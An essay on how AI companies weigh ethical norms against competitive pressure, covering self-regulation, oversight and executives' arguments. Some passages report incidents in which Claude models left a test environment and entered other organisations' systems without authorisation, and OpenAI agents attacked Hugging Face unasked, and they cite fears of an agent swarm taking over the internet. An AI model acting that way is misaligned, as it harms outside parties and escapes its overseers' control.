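# Ethical Norms and Competitive Pressure in the Conduct of AI Developers

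## What counts as an ethical norm, competitive pressure, self-regulation and external oversight?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems say that ethical principles bind them, but that their rivals leave them limited room to act on those principles. Both claims depend on terms that people use loosely. An ethical norm is a standard of conduct that people expect others to follow whether or not the law enforces it. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, investment, staff or influence that a company expects if it follows a standard and its rivals do not. Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes its own rules, checks compliance and enforces them. External oversight means that a body the company does not control checks compliance and can impose consequences.

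### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Three American companies have led the group: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta (Llama) and SpaceX (Grok) also train large models, but *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), a guest commentary for Fortune, treats them as minor competitors. Commentators disagree about who is ahead. Pejic expects a contest between Anthropic and Google, whereas *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), published about a week earlier, describes one between Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance are expanding their investment.

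AI developers compete most visibly for customers. Pejic cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay for direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out much of what Google sells inside its office and cloud products. ChatGPT still leads among consumers.

The labs also compete for capital, because customers' payments do not yet cover their planned spending. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI had sought about $30 billion from private investors and wanted their commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

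Much of this money goes to computing power. The Yicai article puts Anthropic's commitments at over $600 billion, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) at roughly $800 billion, and Parekh's newsletter at $895 billion. The newsletter puts OpenAI's at $750 billion. These estimates date from different weeks of October and November 2026, but they aren't evidence of a trend. Some of the contracts run for years and are hard to cancel, so a lab that has signed them needs its revenue to keep growing.

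The labs also compete for a small pool of researchers and for influence over the rules they will work under. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the American watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, counted over $180 million that AI developers and prominent individuals, including investors, gave to political groups with ties to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections.

Suppose one of these companies wants three more months to test a model. A rival may release first and win the customers, and investors and researchers may follow. The expectation of this loss is competitive pressure, and it can affect the company's decision even if the rival never acts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a blunt statement that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the building of better AI. A race to the bottom occurs when each lab lowers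 its standards, for example by shortening its testing, because the others do.

Three terms describe how companies respond to competitive pressure. A conditional commitment is a promise that lapses or weakens if competitors do not do the same. Mowshowitz read most of the measures for slowing development in Anthropic's October 2026 filing as promises of this type. A costly signal is an action that shows commitment because a company without that commitment would not take it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims such a signal in a passage that Fore quotes, writing that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". An outsider would need to know how much revenue, and for what, before accepting the claim. The replaceability argument is that taking part in something harmful is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it, and do it worse.

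### Four kinds of standard

When a critic says that a lab has broken the rules, the rules in question may be of four kinds.

Law is the most familiar form of external oversight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a Delaware public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic chose this legal form and wrote the purpose itself, but it now has a legal duty to weigh that purpose. Delaware lets only stockholders with a minimum holding sue over the balance the company strikes.

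A professional code covers the members of an occupation, whoever employs them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966, and its current code dates from 2018, according to *The history of digital ethics* (2025). Under the code, members should report signs that a system might cause harm, which would cover an engineer who finds that a model leaks private data. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues that professional ethics cannot be reduced to general ethics, because each profession has imperatives of its own. For example, a defence lawyer acts properly in keeping a guilty client's secret, even though a friend might be wrong to keep the same secret.

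Company principles bind only the firm that adopts them, and that firm can rewrite them. The most important type in AI is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI updated its version, the Preparedness Framework, in 2025.

Common morality, finally, is what people expect of anyone: to tell the truth, keep promises and avoid injuring others. It applies to AI companies too. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Someone who walks into a stranger's house by mistake owes the stranger an explanation, and most people would say the same of a company whose model has done something similar, whatever the law on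 notification requires.

One act can fall under all four kinds, and a breach of each has a different consequence: a court judgment, expulsion from a professional society, a reprimand from the employer, or a loss of trust. The last three kinds are ethical norms in the sense defined above, and many laws began as ethical norms.

AI companies seldom use the word "ethics" for these standards in their own documents. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI had put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word or a related form, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, where 31 of 180 contained it. Wilfley and colleagues see the company as presenting its responsibilities more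 narrowly, and discuss this alongside "ethics-washing", meaning talk of ethics that protects a reputation without constraining anyone. Word counts alone cannot establish that, since a company may follow a moral rule and call it a safety rule.

### Why doctors answer to a licensing body and AI engineers do not

A doctor who commits serious misconduct can lose the right to practise. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the system that makes this possible: professional bodies that oversee training and license practitioners, compulsory further education, enforcement, and a commitment to public service. Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have all of these, but AI engineers have almost none. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) may expel a member who violates its code, but the member can still keep the same job.

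In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the political philosopher Rob Reich told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that AI science was like a "late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers but without the judgment to govern them (Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*, 2022). He said that computer science dates only from the 1950s and 1960s, and that its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s. Hospitals have ethics committees, researchers who want to experiment on people must go through a review board, and the US Food and Drug Administration has to approve drug trials. At the time, however, a person with an AI model could train, deploy and share it without asking anyone.

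Reich's main comparison was with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring together biomedical researchers, who agreed to a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, it ended his career. Other scientists shut him out, journals refused his articles, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich said that almost nobody could name an AI scientist who had lost professional standing because of a model.

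The youth of the field explains less than Reich suggests. Mathematics is thousands of years old and, as the *Primer* points out, is still not a profession in this sense, although some of its branches are. Actuaries, unlike mathematicians in general, have an institution that controls who may practise. AI development also differs from medicine in a practical way, because a doctor treats a patient and can answer for the treatment, while a large organisation builds a frontier model and it is hard to say which engineer's licence a regulator would withdraw.

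Most later attempts at a code have also addressed companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these involves licensing individuals. A pilot scheme at Stanford, already running in 2022, was closer to what Reich wanted. Projects seeking the institute's grants had to pass a review of their ethical and social effects. The scheme could be enforced by refusing funding, but only against people who needed the grant.

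Reich said that "corporate ethics standards don't amount to much" unless they spread to the whole industry, because the bad practice continues elsewhere. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards by example, which it calls the race to the top. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it. After a rival has heard this five times, he said in 2024, it sets up a team to do the same thing. If that happens regularly, Reich's objection is much weaker, but the evidence for it in Fore's article is Amodei's own account.

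### Who writes the rule, who checks it and who can punish a breach

Enforced self-regulation falls between self-regulation and external oversight. Companies write their own rules, and the law requires them to publish and follow those rules.

| | Who writes the rule? | Who checks it? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company, or someone it chooses | The company or its industry |
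| Enforced self-regulation | The company, because the law requires it | The company first, then a public authority | A public authority or a court |
| External oversight | Usually a legislature or regulator | A body that the company does not control | That body or a court |

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. Early tests suggest the model is good at finding security flaws in widely used software. Both the lab's customers and criminals would pay for that ability.

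Under self-regulation, the lab consults its own safety framework, which requires it to add safeguards before releasing such a model. Its staff run the tests, and its executives judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If the executives release the model without the safeguards, or rewrite the framework the week before, the board may object, employees may resign, and newspapers may report it. No one outside the company has the power to stop the release or fine the company for breaking its own policy.

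Under enforced self-regulation, a lab still writes its own framework, but the framework is public and legally binding. A release that contradicts it therefore breaks the law as well as embarrassing the lab. California's SB 53 works broadly in this way. The weakness of this approach is that a lab can comply easily by writing a framework that commits it to little.

Under external oversight, the lab submits its results to an outside body, which may run its own tests and can forbid the release or attach conditions, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The lab, which profits from the release, no longer makes the decision. It has to wait, and the outside body needs enough expertise to understand the results.

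Arrangements often mix these forms, and an outsider's presence does not settle which one is at work. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's models, staff and processes, similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator may see far more than an auditor does but still have no power over a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to classify. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can impose real consequences, because they can generally elect a majority of the board. However, the company created the trust, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

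Formally independent overseers can also gradually lose their independence. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Political spending like that counted by the Campaign Legal Center can lead to capture, although companies may also spend money to obtain stricter rules.

### A short chronology

- **2018.** OpenAI publishes its Charter in April, and Google its AI Principles in June.
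- **July and September 2023.** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more follow, according to a government fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces.
- **November 2023.** The first international AI safety summit, in Britain, produces the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 signatories.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks.
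- **August 2024.** The European Union's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for general-purpose models begin to apply a year later.
- **September and December 2025.** The governors of California and New York sign SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI that Amodei has cited as early templates, as Quartz reported.
- **February 2026.** A summit in India issues the New Delhi Declaration, whose text, in MeriTalk's account, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".
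- **June 2026.** President Trump signs an executive order on 2 June. A voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems supports it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president in September to make that framework public.
- **September 2026.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The president calls it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation.
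- **December 2026.** The six companies agree to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

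## What have AI executives said about setting ordinary rules aside?

AI executives usually discuss one rule at a time, such as copyright, the choice of investors or the timing of a release, rather than ethical norms in general. They explain why their company should not follow the rule or cannot follow it alone. Their explanations rest on five claims: that the rule does not fit AI, that it costs too much, that it binds a company only if rivals follow it too, that the world is not ideal, and that the goal outweighs the rule. None of the executives quoted below says that AI companies are exempt from ethics altogether. Some of their statements are narrower than the versions that circulate.

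### The source of "Either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant"

TechRadar's *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* presented a sentence of Dario Amodei's as a quote of the day about the emerging AI industry. The sentence sounds like a confession that nobody can run an AI company ethically. It comes from Emily Chang's interview with him for the Bloomberg programme *The Circuit*. The interview was released on 17 June 2026, and its transcript is titled *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

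Chang had asked whether Anthropic's early bet on coding and business customers was a decision about values or about business. Amodei answered that a developer needs a business model to pay for expensive AI models, but will run into trouble if that business model "fundamentally conflicts with your values". He called this a catch-22: "Either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." He said it is "far better to pick a business model that is compatible with your values".

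Amodei was therefore describing a trap and advising companies to avoid it. TechRadar included the condition in its article but not in the headline, and without it the advice reads as resignation. His example of a bad fit was the consumer internet, where advertising revenue depends on how long people look at a screen, which gives a company a reason to encourage addiction whatever its founders believe. He argued that businesses pay for useful tools and for suppliers they can trust over many years.

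He claimed only that selling to businesses leaves fewer "hard choices". A later answer in the same interview points to one that remains. Chang observed that a developer can switch from Claude to a rival model in an afternoon, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could not count on customers staying out of inertia and needed the better model. Such a company is still under pressure to build quickly, even if it earns nothing from advertising.

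### Five reasons for an exception

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the US government, in proposals for its AI Action Plan, to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. They relied on fair use, the doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google argued that such exceptions spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

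Both companies said that the law, properly interpreted, already allowed the training, rather than asking for permission to break it. Courts have since taken up that question. But OpenAI's warning about China would apply equally to a rule that was well suited to AI, because the warning is about the rule's disadvantages and who would gain if Americans obeyed it.

**One argument is that following the rule costs too much.** In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. He called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without capital from the region.

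This differs from the copyright submissions, because Amodei accepted that the norm applied to his case and that departing from it was a real drawback. He was still unwilling to accept the losses that keeping it would involve. By his own account, Anthropic has accepted such losses on other occasions. He told Chang that cutting off access to its models in China cost several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of revenue, and that withholding its Mythos model from the public because of the cyber risk had hurt the company commercially. The China figure lends some support to his claim that Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles. It also makes the Gulf memo harder to explain simply as necessity, since a company that can forgo several hundred million dollars has some choice about which principles to keep when doing so reduces its revenue.

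**The rule binds only if rivals follow it.** Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development contain the clearest example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published in September, he set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
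3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The second and third steps depend on others. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

He also limited how far democracies should slow down. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he ties the permissible delay to how far American companies are ahead of their competitors in authoritarian states, above all China. By this reasoning, if American labs were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on extra testing, but after that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. If the lead shrank to two months, so would the permissible delay. The duty to be careful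 therefore depends on the size of the lead, which outsiders can only estimate, and the companies asking for the delay are among those making the estimates.

Amodei has reasoned in a similar way about weapons. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that he said in a February 2026 CBS interview that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Four months later he told Chang that Anthropic would work with the Pentagon but held red lines against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two statements are compatible if the red line on autonomous weapons describes current policy and leaves open what the company would do if an adversary deployed them first.

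OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event on 15 September 2026 that safety and monitoring should come before new capabilities, Hu (2026) reported in *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* for the Shanghai outlet The Paper. Altman also granted that people had reason to fear that competition would prevent AI companies from putting safety first. Quartz drew a harsher conclusion from an essay that Amodei published in January 2026, which it took to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. That wording is Quartz's own, but it is close to what Altman conceded.

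In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company wrote that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and closer attention to whether AI systems have moral status. It said that competition, shortages of time and resources, and immature science shaped its own work, but it accepted full responsibility for its actions.

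Anthropic here described a better standard and admitted that it was not meeting it, whereas most companies defend their conduct as correct. The admission is candid, but it also helps Anthropic by attributing part of its conduct to circumstances that no single company controls. How much this excuses the company depends on how many of those circumstances it helped to create and which precautions it could have taken anyway, and the passage does not settle either question.

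**The goal outweighs the rule.** Amodei wrote in the September essay that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. As a personal reason, he added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He repeated to Chang his estimate that the chance of civilisational collapse is between 10% and 25%, and argued that Anthropic's work lowers that chance more than it raises it.

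Ordinary morality would forbid a company to expose strangers to a danger of that size for the sake of any product. Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing its effects with what would happen if it did not exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described the founding idea as reducing the overall risk below what it would otherwise be. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His comparison is a version of the replaceability argument, which needs separate examination.

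Other executives have made remarks that resemble this claim without making it. Mills reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, recently repeated his old view that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will leave the human race "like pet Labradors". A person can make that bleak forecast without thinking that the result would justify anything. Altman, by contrast, told Fortune in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do, and that it could do the work better as a private company.

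### The race to the top, as Amodei describes it

Amodei believes that a company can raise a standard by itself, which would be impossible if rules bound only those whose rivals also followed them. In the September essay he wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic had set out to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He called the result a race to the top.

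The November essay contains Amodei's fullest account of how it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes technical safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Its practices attract talented people, so competitors copy those practices to keep their staff. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public and governments oversee the industry. Amodei said the phrase did not mean that Anthropic should hurry to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Being first to powerful AI is a separate aim, and someone could support either without the other.

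He explains in most detail how recruitment spreads a practice to rivals. He wrote that when his new employees pass messages to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests in a market can produce a public good that none of them planned. The process can work without any company becoming more virtuous, as long as the companies want to hire the same engineers.

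In the June interview, Amodei divided the process into a carrot and a stick. For the carrot, he cited Demis Hassabis, whom he has known for fifteen years. Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, and Anthropic wanted to do something in biology too. DeepMind in turn took up interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), which Anthropic had studied. The stick is the embarrassment of not following a good practice once most of the industry does. Amodei said that the remaining companies often adopt it "grudgingly" while pretending to do something different. He wanted "the trustworthy actors" to join together and leave the others little choice but to follow.

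Dario Amodei's favourite precedent is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a safety framework that requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, he said that Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a policy and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes copies a rival too. The example shows that a practice can spread without a law. But two companies can publish frameworks with the same headings and very different thresholds, so the number of frameworks is weak evidence that standards rose.

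At the same event Amodei said that Anthropic, before it had any product, held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months. It did so partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to be the company to "kick off a race". He said the delay had real commercial consequences and set the company's culture. Restraint by one firm did not prevent the race, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards.

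Amodei also recognises that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but speeds up the whole field because competitors must beat each strong model it releases. In the November essay he called this "a real tension" and said that Anthropic had handled it imperfectly, with many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he added that the race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not leading. If so, the case for staying in the lead is weaker than the main text suggests, because a laboratory could accept second place and keep some of its influence.

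By the autumn of 2026, Amodei no longer thought that setting an example was enough. Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and in November he outlined principles for legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement. His later writing treats the race to the top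 as a complement to the law.

### How Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg replied

The September essay appeared on the morning of Saturday the 12th. According to Berkowitz, Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour, which surprised observers because he had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman followed early in the afternoon. In the evening, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

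Altman's reply contained the only new promise. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called this a main subject of recent discussion at OpenAI, and said the company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access ("we will do the same"). *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post in full. Altman gave no date, evaluator or rate of progress. He promised to match the one step Anthropic had already taken alone, but offered only agreement on the pace of development. Even so, he promised to copy a competitor's practice within hours of its announcement, which fits what the race to the top predicts, though he had yet to carry it out.

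On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disputed the idea that competition and safety conflict. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in a post quoted in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, and a misaligned one does something other than what the user wants. Zuckerberg concluded that laboratories have a "strong natural incentive" to fix the problem, and predicted that those which neglected alignment would fall behind. He also pointed to legal liability, since a company whose model causes harm may have to pay for it.

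He offered Meta's own conduct as evidence. According to Hu, he said the company had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without first asking anyone else to do the same. Hu took this as a dig at Amodei. If the delay happened as described, Meta accepted a delay that its rivals did not share, which counts against the claim that competition makes such restraint impossible.

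The argument from customers applies better to some dangers than to others. A user who orders a train ticket and receives a hotel booking will switch suppliers. But a user who asks an agent to break into a stranger's network has no reason to complain if it succeeds, and the stranger is not a customer. For harm to outsiders, Zuckerberg's case depends on liability, which works only if a victim can trace the damage to a model and a court will make its developer pay.

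Zuckerberg and Amodei were closer on other points. Zuckerberg endorsed independent evaluators as good practice and wanted a larger and more varied group of them. He also argued that laboratories should spend most of their computing power on serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, the process that most alarmed Amodei. But he rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) summarized his position as leaving safety up to each company. Later in the month, he said that firms could pause development over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

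In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) placed Zuckerberg nearer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". According to Hu, Huang goes further than Zuckerberg did, regarding safety as an engineering problem and saying the industry needs no new laws or regulation. Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these companies train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

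Musk said on the Saturday that Amodei was right. Three days later he answered Zuckerberg's post with a single approving word, which is too little to establish that he held either position.

### The dispute over "surrendering free will"

On 25 November 2026 Axios published Mills's report that AI leaders were clashing over "surrendering human free will". Her unnamed sources said it was a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. They said some employees agreed that people would give up authority safely, and in many cases should. The reasoning was that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. This reasoning lets a goal outweigh the rule that people should govern themselves.

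The phrase about free will goes further than the view that the sources described. Mills attributed to critics the fear that handing over some decisions would be a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will, and the headline turned that fear into the subject of the dispute. She also listed things that Amodei had said in public:

- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems could lead scientific research and "be ordering humans" around.
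- In an essay of the same year he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.
- In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI.

Mills noted that he had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

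Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He demanded that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which people have good reason to reject even though a ruler may decide faster than a parliament. His main complaint was that the report had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called the first "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*) and had mixed views on the second.

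The distinction fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without ruling anyone, and a reader of the February interview could think he meant only that. The distinction fits the 2024 essay less well, because deciding who receives a society's resources is among the main things governments do. In that essay, he had offered the idea as a possibility, not a recommendation, and had suggested that the AI systems' judgments might derive from human values. His post did not address his previous remarks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out.

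Axios told Castro that it stood by the report. Both accounts may well be accurate, since Mills's sources were describing opinions among the staff and Amodei was denying an opinion of his own. His denial can't establish what his employees believe, and his published remarks are better evidence of his own views than anonymous employees' accounts are.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". At a *New York Times* conference in November, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei later used the same phrase about AI government. Castro concluded that the executives may be closer to one another in practice than their language suggests.

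Amodei drew a less friendly conclusion from the overlap, accusing unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a competitor, sided with him against the slogans. Outsiders could test Amodei's charge by comparing how much each company's agents may do before a person has to approve. Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about the wording, because it had listed its shares the week before, and on the day of the exchange they fell below their price on the first day of trading.

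Mills's first report also quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who distinguished between expecting a handover and wanting one. He told her that the expectation was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, but that they disagree about whether a handover would be good. A person who says they expect to lose control may be arguing for it, warning against it, or simply making a prediction, and an anonymous account of office conversation often won't record which.

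## Does the argument that someone worse would build it hold up?

Dario Amodei's defence of Anthropic, that AI would be more dangerous if the company did not exist, is a version of the replaceability argument. No executive has set it out as a list of premises, but what Amodei and his critics have written suggests this one:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. A more careful builder lowers the risk for everyone.
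3. A careful builder has influence only at the front of the field.
4. A company cannot stay at the front without departing from some ordinary standards.
5. Therefore the company may depart from those standards.

The first four lines are claims of fact and the fifth is a moral conclusion, so a defender also needs the premise that a large enough reduction in risk outweighs the wrong. The fourth line covers only departures that the company cannot avoid, so a lab that takes a dictator's money has to show that it would have fallen behind without the money, not just that it helped.

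### The factual premises

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would carry on. Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The claim that development would continue without one company is hard to dispute, but it leaves out timing. If the technology arrived in 2040 rather than 2028, researchers could use the extra years to learn how to control it.

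Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has used up some of that time. He joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before he published the letter. In his view, Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by helping China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He does not estimate how much time was lost.

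No company can stop the race alone, but all of them could stop it by agreement, so the premise may be true of each company but not of all of them together. A defender of the argument can answer that no such agreement exists and that a company must decide under existing conditions. That is fair, though the companies' conduct partly determines how long those conditions last.

On the second premise, Amodei argues that developers' choices affect the chance of disaster, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds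 that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show which developer is the careful one. OpenAI's founders created the company in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Both groups relied on the second premise, and each added a competitor. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of the other leading developers, however they behave, because it justifies advancing frontier AI by its distrust of them. Jacob Coxon, who did research on pretraining (the first main stage of training a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

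The argument has some support even from a critic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Even a company that really is more careful can raise the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If the company enters the field, it has a one in three chance of finishing first, and the risk in that case is 10%. The overall risk is then one third of 10% plus two thirds of the risk if a rival finishes first, so it exceeds 20% if the risk with a rival first is above 25%.

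| Effect of the newcomer on its rivals | Risk if a rival finishes first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| They copy its safety practices | 15% | 13.3% |
| None | 20% | 16.7% |
| They hurry a little | 25% | 20% |
| They hurry more | 30% | 23.3% |

The newcomer is equally careful in every row. In this example, its entry helps if it raises the danger from its rivals by less than five percentage points and does harm if it raises that danger by more. Amodei's argument for a race to the top claims that the first row describes the world, while Zarkesh's letter suggests that one of the last two does. Nobody has measured the effect on rivals, so people who agree about how careful Anthropic is can still disagree about whether it should exist.

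The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. CA23 counts influence over policy among the benefits of commercial success, and Zarkesh also sees real value in a position from which a company can influence the industry. But Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force. In Zarkesh's account, the position that Anthropic thought it needed also moved forward over time. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

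A lead also lets a company stop and test while the others catch up. CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to do this, and expects it to have less than a month. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's years of racing will give it only a few weeks for testing.

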